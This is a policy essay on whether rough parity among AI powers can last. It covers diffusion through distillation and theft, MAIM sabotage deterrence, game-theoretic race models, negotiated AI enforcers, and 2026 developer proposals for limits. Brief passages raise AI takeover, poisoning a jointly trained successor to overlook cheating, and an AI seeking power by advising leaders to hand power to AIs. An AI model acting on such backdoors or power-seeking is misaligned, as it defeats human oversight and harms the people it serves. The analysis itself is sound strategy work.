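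Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a similar problem in a discussion of his talk *distributed vs centralized agents*. Citizens may all hate a dictator and still be unable to act together to remove him. Ngo thinks groups can sometimes solve this problem without appointing a leader, if their members value honesty for its own sake and can trust what the others say. A commenter replied that the citizens are mostly selfish, and each would rather stay safe while others take the risk. AI companies that all want to stop the leading company could easily behave the same way when that company offers them cheap access to a better model.

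### Is dominance just easier to imagine?

Ngo suspects that dominance seems natural partly because centralized outcomes are easier to imagine. In his talk, he says he thinks centralized agents are more efficient, while distributed agents, whose parts are more independent, are more robust. Robustness means performing well in situations that nobody predicted, so it is hard to model formally. If Ngo is right, the usual models leave out the main advantage of a world with many powers.

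Bertrand Russell made a prediction in 1951 that seems to fit this suspicion. He expected that by 2000, unless something unforeseeable happened, humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or come under a single world government. None of these happened. Instead, the rival nuclear powers settled into an uneasy standoff that lasted for decades.

However, an outcome can be easy to imagine and also likely. A commenter on Ngo's talk argued that parity will end when some AI becomes able to stop the others from progressing, and that it would do so to keep an AI with different goals from overtaking it. If two AIs reached that point together, the commenter expected them to cooperate to stop the rest. Ngo's suspicion doesn't refute this argument, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that an AI could get that far ahead of all the others, which is what the disputes over hoarding and leaks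 are about.

### Institutions as a brake

A lead in AI models matters less if everyone takes a long time to put them to use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the capabilities will (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier work by two of the three, compares AI to electricity and the internet. American cities had central power stations in the 1880s, but most factories did not reorganize around electric motors until the 1920s.

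Kapoor and colleagues write about society in general, not the balance of power. But if they are right, an actor with the best model would need years to turn it into better factories or a better army, and its rivals could use those years to get a similar model. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would give rivals models to use in the meantime.

Delays in adopting AI are shortest inside the AI companies. A laboratory can give a new model to its researchers the day it finishes training, without waiting for a regulator or retraining a large workforce. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to measure it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, frontier AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected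 the resulting papers. This is evidence against fully automated research so far, but the group intends to repeat the tests regularly because the models are changing quickly.

Wide availability also isn't the same as parity. A country that relies on a foreign company's model can lose access to it. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power during a dispute over taxes or regulation. And according to *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and politics, closed models were already facing increasing restrictions by July 2026. (A closed model is one whose owner lets people use it without letting them download it.)

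### Rankings, lags and resources

Among American companies, the public record of 2025 looks like a close race. On LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, first place passed from one company to another at least four times that year. xAI's Grok 3 took the lead in February, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in March, and OpenAI's GPT-5 led in August. xAI regained first place with Grok 4.1 on November 17, then lost it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro a day later.

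This counts against a strong form of the view that a lead in AI helps a company extend it, at least for 2025. If the best model had already given its maker a large advantage in building the next one, rivals should have had more trouble overtaking that company. But popularity in short conversations is a crude measure of capability, and a model can win votes through a pleasant style.

The record between countries is different. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months, and no Chinese model had taken the lead. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by an average of about three months. The two figures don't conflict, because the open-weight average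 also includes American models such as Meta's.

A seven-month lag is short compared with the decades that often separated countries in earlier technologies. But it is also evidence that Chinese companies had followed closely for three years without catching up. *All Watched Over* describes the United States in July 2026 as still leading at the frontier but falling behind on open-weight models. Rivals can download those models, so a Chinese lead there helps followers everywhere, including American ones.

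The cost of frontier AI makes it harder for rivals to catch up. *All Watched Over* compares today's systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Computers later became small enough for people to own, but the most capable AI has been moving into ever larger data centers. In 2024 American organizations produced 40 notable models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three, according to Segal. He thinks countries such as India, Japan and South Korea may never catch up if AI keeps needing huge amounts of energy and capital and also begins to improve itself. Parity might then persist among a few companies in two countries while almost everyone else fell further behind.

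### How methods reach rivals

Publication has been the easiest way for methods to spread. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies have since become more guarded. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method. But even a secretive company shows rivals what is possible when it releases a product. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well in mathematics and programming, and published an account of how it had trained the model.

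Rivals can also train on a model's outputs, a method called distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can transfer skills that cost the leader a lot to develop. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. The leader can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but it can't easily stop all copying while it has millions of customers. But the follower can distill only models it can use, so it always starts after the leader has finished building the model.

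People carry methods between companies too. An experienced researcher knows which ideas failed as well as which ones worked, and can save a new employer months of experiments. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Britain once banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 after memorizing how its cotton-spinning machines worked, and built them in Rhode Island. As Kokotajlo observed, people would carry less knowledge between companies if AIs did the research and fewer people understood it.

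Theft is the fastest channel because a trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets the whole capability at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand the best-equipped states. People generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. The two philosophers conclude that a huge lead is unlikely as long as competitors can steal the leader's model. That is plausible for a rival that steals repeatedly, but a single theft copies only one model, which the leader may replace within months. Readers of Kokotajlo's argument also disagreed about whether the thief would have time to learn to use the stolen work as well as its creators.

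All these channels deliver ideas or software, which are of limited use without computing power. One reader compared AI to the battleships of the early 20th century. A better design gave a navy little lasting advantage, because every country with enough shipyards switched to it and the arms race began again. AI's equivalent of shipyards is chips, power plants and data centers.

Export controls are meant to keep a rival short of advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The American chipmaker Nvidia then designed the H800, which met the new limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly, and the United States banned that too a year later. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. So the controls did not stop a Chinese company from coming close to the frontier with a fairly small number of weaker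 chips. They do more to limit how many copies of a model a follower can run once it has one, even if it stole the model.

### Hidden leads

Public rankings compare the models that companies have released, but a company can use its newest model for research long before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months its public models were weaker than the best one it had internally.

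Such delays distort the measured lag only when they differ between companies. Suppose a leader keeps a model for seven months before releasing it, and a follower matches it three months after the release. If the follower also held its model back for seven months, it really is three months behind. If it released the model as soon as it was ready, it is ten months behind. A leader can hide its progress by lengthening its delay, which also protects the model from distillation. But as Christiano described, a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell. A company with other products, or a government behind it, can go without that revenue for longer.

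Close competition in 2025 is also weak evidence of how close rivals would be if AI did most of the research. People did most of it in 2025, and they could change jobs, read each other's papers and think of the same ideas independently. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, which helps it keep up while research depends on people. If AIs take over, the number of researchers a country has will depend largely on its chips, and by the 2025 figures the total performance of the United States' AI chips was five times that of China's. The followers would lose their advantage in people just as the leader's research began to speed up.

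Governments may also stop tolerating the openness that has kept rivals close. Talent still moves between laboratories and countries, and many frontier models are open-weight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this as evidence that no real race to AGI is under way, since both would be quite unlikely in a race. A government that decided to race could restrict publication, hiring and access to its best models. It could also merge its domestic companies into one project, which would end the competition that currently limits each of them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* disputes that such a merger is inevitable and tentatively concludes that it would be harmful because it would concentrate power. If a government took these steps anyway, foreign followers would have to rely mostly on theft, their own researchers and whatever chips they could get.

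## The view that parity lasts only if rivals threaten sabotage

A state that cannot catch up with the leader in AI may still be able to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such sabotage could deter states from bidding aggressively for sole dominance, a theory they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could still retaliate after a first strike.

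Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates a prediction about artificial superintelligence (ASI) from a recommendation. The prediction is that great powers will threaten each other's most advanced AI projects whether or not anyone advises them to. The recommendation is that they should make this standoff more orderly and more likely, because it offers the safest feasible route to superintelligence. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the standoff is a bad idea.

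Both claims are about states. MAIM would not stop one American company from pulling ahead of another, because a company that sabotaged a domestic competitor would face prosecution.

### Why a rival would not wait

A state that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could design new weapons faster than anyone else, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. If the state lost control, the superintelligence could threaten every country. A rival therefore has reason to interfere even if it doesn't know which of these will happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the risk of losing control as a reason for a government not to race, while in MAIM the same risk gives other countries, even allies, a reason to stop a government that races.

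Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises would not remove the motive for sabotage, since Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They also take no comfort from today's small gap between the United States and China, because they expect automated research to widen it.

However, a government acts on what it believes about AI, and it may not believe that a rival's project could suddenly put it at a profound disadvantage. Mazarr, of the American policy research organization RAND, wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in early 2026 that Chinese experts, by most accounts, saw the competition as gradual and did not expect such a moment. If Chinese leaders still think this way when an American project begins to advance rapidly, they may not threaten to sabotage it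 in time.

### The ladder and the conditions for stability

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe interference. It begins with spying and covert operations that degrade a rival's training runs, continues through open cyberattacks, and reaches physical attacks on data centers or their power supply. A state that starts with the milder steps can show that it is serious while leaving time to negotiate. In principle, the rival backs down before either side escalates much further.

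For deterrence by sabotage to be stable, states need to see enough of each other's projects to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary data center serving customers. They also need some shared understanding of what would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a threshold, and expect continuing talks between governments to make it more precise. Data center inspections, conducted partly by AI, could later supplement spying.

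The projects also have to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and advise against protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a breakout. Governments would therefore have to deliberately leave some of their countries' most valuable assets exposed. This would be hard in the United States, where private companies own most of these assets and want to protect them from both thieves and foreign governments.

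### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | Progress toward dominance in AI |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival's AI becomes decisive |
| What the responder needs to know | That an attack has happened, and who launched it | How close the rival's project is |
| What keeps the balance | Retaliatory weapons that can survive an attack | AI projects that cannot survive one |
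| What the target stands to lose | Its cities | Its AI project, and more if the conflict spreads |
| Intended duration | No set end | Some years |

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War stayed stable because each side knew that striking first was futile, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first and to expect that the strike will succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not require a state to survive an attack before it acts, because the state sabotages a project for being dangerous, not in retaliation. They also think anonymous sabotage can deter, because a government may hesitate to spend billions on a project that will probably fail, even if it doesn't know who would sabotage it. But the escalation ladder depends on communication. If a training run breaks down and its owners blame a software bug, the saboteur has gained time without delivering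 a warning. Sabotage that delivers a clear warning is harder to deny, and so more likely to bring retaliation.

They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Those efforts show that states do sabotage projects they fear, but that the results can be temporary. The Stuxnet computer worm ruined about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, yet by 2013 Iran had installed roughly twice as many as it had before the attack. American aircraft bombed its enrichment sites in 2025. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them, which makes the upper part of the escalation ladder much more dangerous for them.

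### Detecting a bid in time

MAIM depends on good intelligence because states have to respond before the danger arrives. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways that intelligence could fail. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that puts China far ahead.

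Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if bids for dominance are rare. Suppose an agency watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is such a bid. It has a 90% chance of recognizing the real bid and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average it will flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. It could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss the real bid more often.

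Arnold doubts that chips and data centers, the easiest things to count from outside, reveal enough about a rival's progress, because better algorithms can produce large gains without visible construction. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. The United States also has at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites, so watching them all takes a lot of effort.

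A fast transition to superintelligence makes these problems worse. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which they think leaves plenty of time to act. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AGI becomes superintelligence in a little over five months. A government that needed three months to become confident and one more to prepare would have just enough time. If the process took six weeks, the government would have to act on its first suspicions or do nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could choose an earlier threshold if this one proved too late, but that would cover more harmless projects.

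Spying also affects parity directly, because a spy with enough access to judge a rival's progress may be able to steal its model. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* raises the possibility that a follower could stay competitive through theft. Such a follower would have less reason to sabotage the leader. The leader will find it hard to allow the spying that reassures its rival and still prevent theft.

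### Is the threat credible?

In 2025, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, made the best-known criticism of MAIM. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, that there is no obvious moment to start one, and that whoever reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it.

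Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is quite easy to disrupt because it needs data centers too large and too hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. This is a good argument that sabotage could delay one project, which wouldn't require destroying a country's whole AI industry, but it is less convincing as an argument that sabotage could stop a determined country for good. The country would still have its researchers, their knowledge and its other data centers.

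Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without specifying the exact threshold for carrying it out. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. But while an attack on a power grid is a single event, research is automated gradually, with AI taking over some parts well before others. Delaney notes that a leader could exploit this by expanding its training runs in steps, each too small to justify an attack.

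Rehman, Mazarr and Mueller also doubt that the threat would change a government's decision. A government loses its program whether it halts the work or continues and suffers sabotage. If those losses are equal, continuing is the better choice, since the sabotage might fail. To deter the government, the threat has to carry some further loss, such as billions wasted on a ruined project or the danger of a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a very determined rival might continue anyway, but say the threat would still force it to spend money on protection and push it toward less alarming methods, which would slow it down without deterring it.

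The critics' most serious charge is that MAIM would make war more likely. They expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed thresholds and inspections would reduce it. Their reply is fair for secret races, but announcing a policy of sabotage also gives a rival a reason to hide its projects, which makes false alarms more likely. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a middle position. It tests the proposal against the usual requirements for deterrence, including a clear threshold, a credible threat and adequate monitoring, and concludes that MAIM would need changes to meet them.

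Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step, taking the United States as the leader. There is a 70% chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, there is a 60% chance that it will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%, while the chance of such sabotage, whether or not the United States backs down, is about 42%. In the 17% that makes up the difference, the sabotage works but the United States refuses to back down, which is probably the most dangerous outcome for peace. These are one analyst's judgments, but they imply that sabotage could well happen without producing the restraint that MAIM is supposed to produce.

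### Sabotage in game theory

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When they play once, cooperation gives the most economic growth, yet in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

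MAIM's supporters want a state to sabotage a rival only if the rival bids for dominance, and they hope the threat will make sabotage unnecessary. In Root's one-shot game, however, each state would sabotage even a cooperative rival. The two might stay at parity if they did each other equal damage, but both would be poorer.

Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that arrive with breakthroughs in AI. All three make competition and instability worse. Repetition usually helps players cooperate because they can punish past defections, but it may not help if a player that gains an early advantage becomes too strong for the other to punish. Root's last version includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others. If these are large enough, the two states can have reason to cooperate in limiting that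 spread.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a related model that makes the role of shared danger easier to see. Two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A; the other receives B.

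In a simplified case with invented numbers, A is 10 and B is 4. If both countries choose the same strategy, they are equally likely to develop AGI first, but a country that accelerates alone is certain to be first. If either country develops AGI by accelerating, the extra dangers lower both countries' payoffs. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Shared cost | Own strategy | If the rival stays at baseline | If the rival accelerates |
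|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Baseline | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | Accelerate | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | Baseline | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | Accelerate | 6 | 3 |

With a cost of 2, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5 when they could have had 7. With a cost of 4, a country does best by accelerating if its rival accelerates and by staying at baseline if its rival does. Mutual restraint can then last if each country trusts the other to keep to it. This is possible whenever the shared cost is more than half the difference between A and B. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of being first, although countries may still race.

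A threat of sabotage could have a similar effect. Suppose the shared loss is 2, and the threat takes another 2 points from any country that accelerates. Accelerating alone now yields 6, less than the 7 from mutual restraint. But if both accelerate, each gets 3, more than the 2 it would get by holding back alone. So even an effective threat makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, and each country still has to be able to see what the other is doing. The example also leaves out the harm to the country that carries out the sabotage, which could be enormous in a conflict between nuclear powers.

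### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

Critics of MAIM have proposed other ways to keep the peace while AI advances. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers how a state can avert attacks on its AI projects, including the attacks that MAIM relies on. The state can use denial, making an attack unlikely to succeed by guarding and hiding data centers, keeping spare capacity, or even striking the attacker's forces first. It can threaten punishment that would outweigh the attacker's gains. Or it can offer reassurance and rewards so that the rival finds the status quo tolerable. Mueller points to Japan in 1941, which began a disastrous war partly because the alternative looked so bad.

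Each approach has its problems. Defense is hard because an AI industry has many weak points, and an attacker needs to find only one. Punishment works poorly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Retaliation in kind also may not deter a state that is losing the race, since such a state might gladly sacrifice its own weaker project to destroy the leader's. Reassurance takes time to overcome a bad reputation.

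The approaches can also conflict, because a state cannot make its data centers as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals. Mueller favors measures that avoid this conflict, such as better means of tracing cyberattacks, which protect a state without threatening anyone. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its army, though he admits that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

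Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, draws on denial and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its data centers, power grid and society harder to disrupt. Mazarr concedes that the promises would not be enough on their own because there is too little trust.

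Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put even less weight on who is ahead. They propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If this worked, a state could trail in AI and still be safe, much as Waltz thought a small nuclear force could protect China from a far larger one.

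These proposals and MAIM disagree most sharply about protecting data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja see a heavily protected project as a warning that its owner may be preparing to dominate, while Mazarr thinks protection removes the temptation to attack. Which view is right depends largely on how suddenly AI could give one state an overwhelming advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and its military use. In that case, a well-protected foreign project would not be an emergency. But if automated research opened a decisive gap within months, protection would let the leader finish undisturbed, and a promise not to attack would leave the follower with few options. The evidence on software research doesn't rule out either case.

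### How long the standoff could last

MAIM seems better suited to delaying the end of parity than to preventing it. Even supporters such as Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold only for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

Sabotage preserves parity only if it slows the leader more than the followers. If sabotage delayed the American companies by six months while Chinese ones kept working, China's seven-month average lag would shrink to one month. If the United States retaliated and caused an equal delay, the lag would stay at seven months. Followers without strong AI programs would gain time but not parity. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a state in this position, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

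The delay would also become harder to repeat. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. After three years, a project that once needed eight large data centers would need only one, which is easier to hide or protect. A threat that works against today's large sites could weaken just as small sites became able to train dangerous models. Inspections might solve this, but states would have to agree to them first.

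The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race might be safer (Kreps and colleagues). MAIM would prolong that period unless it also made projects more visible. Covert interference during that period would probably not start a major war, since states already carry out cyberattacks on each other without starting one. But covert interference is also the kind least likely to stop a government that believes it is about to win. A rival that still wanted to stop that government would have to consider attacking a nuclear power's territory.

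## The view that rivals will replace parity with an agreement

A standoff that depends on threats of sabotage is costly and dangerous for everyone in it, so rivals have a reason to look for something better. Some writers on AI strategy think powerful AI will let rival states make agreements that no state could trust before, and that these agreements will end with one shared authority, a negotiated singleton, in control of all major weapons.

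### Why rivals don't settle today

Rivalry is expensive even without war. Two states that each spend 3% of their income deterring the other could spend it on something else if both disarmed. War costs far more, so, as the political scientist James Fearon argued, there is almost always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Even a state that is nearly certain to win would do better to settle for most of what it wants and avoid the losses of fighting.

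Even rivals whose goals are completely incompatible can both do better by agreeing than by fighting. Suppose two AI systems each want all of some resource. The stronger would win a war 70% of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resource. If they fight, the stronger can expect 56% of the original resource and the weaker 24%. If they instead draw lots for all of it, with a 70% chance for the stronger, they can expect 70% and 30%. The exception is an actor that values its rival's losses in themselves, because it would count some of the destruction as a gain.

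Agreements between rival states often fail because states hide their real strength, so neither side knows what terms the other would accept. They also fail because of the commitment problem, since a state that disarms has only its rival's promise to protect it. Courts enforce contracts within a country, but rival states have no enforcer above them that can detect cheating, punish it and keep each side's secrets.

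Groups of states have sometimes created a common authority, but neither the American nor the European case is close to two hostile nuclear powers disarming together. The American states had just fought a war on the same side when they gave a federal government control of military force, and that government later had to fight a civil war to keep 11 of them. The members of the European Union gave up parts of their sovereignty in exchange for common rules, but the EU has no army of its own, and Britain was free to leave.

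### AI systems as the enforcer

An AI in control of weapons might guarantee that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can do. It might also examine each side's secret weapons programs and confirm that they comply with a treaty, without revealing the details to the other side. Such an agreement would require AI systems that can construct it and political leaders who trust those systems enough to accept it.

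Rivals' AIs could build trust in some ways that human negotiators can't. They could inspect each other's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They could also train a successor together, or keep its weights in joint custody so that neither side could change them alone.

However, inspecting a model's weights does not by itself reveal how it will behave. One side could also sabotage a jointly trained successor, perhaps with training examples that teach it to overlook a particular kind of cheating. Any tool for finding the sabotage would need checking too. Supporters reply that rivals don't need certainty, because countries sign treaties without knowing each other's intentions. This is a good reply for an agreement on how many chips each side may use, since a state that discovers cheating can start building again. It is much weaker for an enforcer that holds all the weapons,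 because the victim of a hidden flaw might have no way to recover.

Leaders may also refuse to hand over their weapons. Supporters expect armies and economies to become so automated that leaders will already trust AIs with critical functions. Those AIs could negotiate the deal and explain why it is better than the alternatives. But a government can still try to overrule an AI that runs its army, and it would lose that option if it gave its missiles to a shared enforcer. Leaders would also have reason to distrust an AI that advised them to give power to AIs, since an AI that wanted power for itself would give the same advice.

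The enforcer's strength creates another problem. The agreement doesn't bind a government that can switch the enforcer off, but if no government can, they have no remedy when the enforcer turns out to be flawed. The major powers could compromise by requiring unanimous agreement to change the enforcer's rules or disband it. No single power could then back out, though the compromise would also depend on the enforcer obeying an order to disband.

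### Whether small agreements would grow

Rivals could start with small agreements. Supporters of this view expect these to lead to broader ones, perhaps very quickly, because rivals who found terms they could all accept would rather make those terms permanent than leave the balance of power open to challenge.

Arms control treaties have often collapsed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses and in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, but the United States withdrew from the first treaty in 2002 and the second in 2019. Neither treaty had an enforcer above the two parties, so their collapse doesn't refute the prediction. But rivals would probably also make their first agreements on AI before anyone trusted an AI to enforce them, and those agreements could collapse in the same way.

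Negotiators may also run out of time. The talks that produced the 1972 treaty took two and a half years, several times as long as the step from AGI to superintelligence in Burtsev's fastest scenario. Rapid change makes the commitment problem worse. It also makes failing to agree more dangerous, which supporters think would lead rivals to negotiate while they can still threaten the leader. A critic expects the higher stakes to lead to war instead, because the uncertainty would become intolerable. Much depends on whether AI improves verification before it makes a decisive lead possible.

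A successful agreement could still be a bad one. Its terms would reflect who held power when it was made, and it could lock in those parties' aims permanently. If the AIs were loyal to individual leaders, a few leaders could divide the world among themselves and take everyone else's share. Countries outside the agreement might see little difference between it and conquest, since the enforcer would have to stop them from building dangerous weapons even though they had not signed.

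### Could hostile parity last forever?

David Matolcsi, who favors a long pause in AI development, argues that a unipolar outcome is likely. If no one ever comes to dominate, he reasons, hostile great powers will keep large armies and aim missiles at each other forever, even as they build superintelligences and spread into space. This would require either that no gap between them is ever decisive or that whoever has the advantage always declines to use it. Matolcsi considers this possible but unlikely. He finds it more plausible that an AI takes over, one country wins, or a coalition forms peacefully.

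The argument is strong if the danger to parity never goes away. Suppose parity has a 10% chance of ending in each decade and never returns once it ends. It then has a 35% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.5% chance of lasting five centuries. If the chance of ending starts at 10% but halves every decade, perhaps because defenses improve or the powers become friendlier, parity has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. So the argument depends on whether new technology keeps creating opportunities to dominate. Even if it does, we can't use the argument to predict when parity will end, and Bertrand Russell's failed forecast for 2000 is a reason not to pick a date.

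Matolcsi concludes that the world should stop scaling up AI once one country or coalition has military dominance, if it hasn't stopped sooner. At that point, fear of a rival is no longer a reason to continue. An AI trusted to keep the peace and prevent anyone from building a superintelligence also has a narrower job than one trusted to design its own successors. The plan would be safer only if the dominant power did stop, and Matolcsi acknowledges that it would be tempted to continue.

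### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a negotiated route in detail. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it Plan A because they recommend it, not because they predict it. In their scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's release in July.

The scenario centers on a joint system for regulating AI, as Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A*. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe, without fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead. According to *Executive summary*, the countries would declare all computing power, pause training, and then resume it with their research open to each other.

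Open research would help preserve parity while the deal lasted, because neither country could build a lead on secret methods. In Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars, the wind would supply nearly all the acceleration. The plan also gives each country kill switches for the other's AI, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo presents this in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* as part of a principle that progress should stay reversible. MAIM relies on a similar vulnerability, but under Plan A both countries would agree to it in advance and would not need to attack each other's data centers from outside.

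Kill switches work only on hardware that the other side knows about. Hidden hardware is less of a problem under an agreement that allows some AI development than under a complete halt. A secret project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic value beside much larger legal projects, but it might take the lead if everyone else had stopped.

In the scenario, AIs outperform the best human experts by 2035. The two countries then pause for at least five years to study them, and eventually hand power to AIs they trust. Matolcsi points out that the nations keep their armies until late in the story, which leaves it unclear how all nine nuclear powers come to give up their arsenals. Plan A therefore explains how to manage parity more fully than it explains how parity ends. Its creators also don't think cooperation is the most likely outcome. They give a 40% chance to two less cooperative plans,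 in which the United States and China race, and another 30% to a plan they consider worse.

### What developers proposed in 2026

AI companies proposed more modest agreements. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only the first of the plan's three steps was a commitment. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the other two steps depended on everyone else. In November, Amodei added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

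Also in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

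In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose to hold several companies below the same limit, not to create a singleton. The plan would tend to preserve parity among the companies, and they value competition partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and report that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September hurt OpenAI competitively. But as Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal therefore lacks an enforcer, as did earlier agreements between rivals.

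### The problem of measuring parity

Rivals that agree to a common limit need a shared way to measure their systems. One measure for language models is perplexity. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead.

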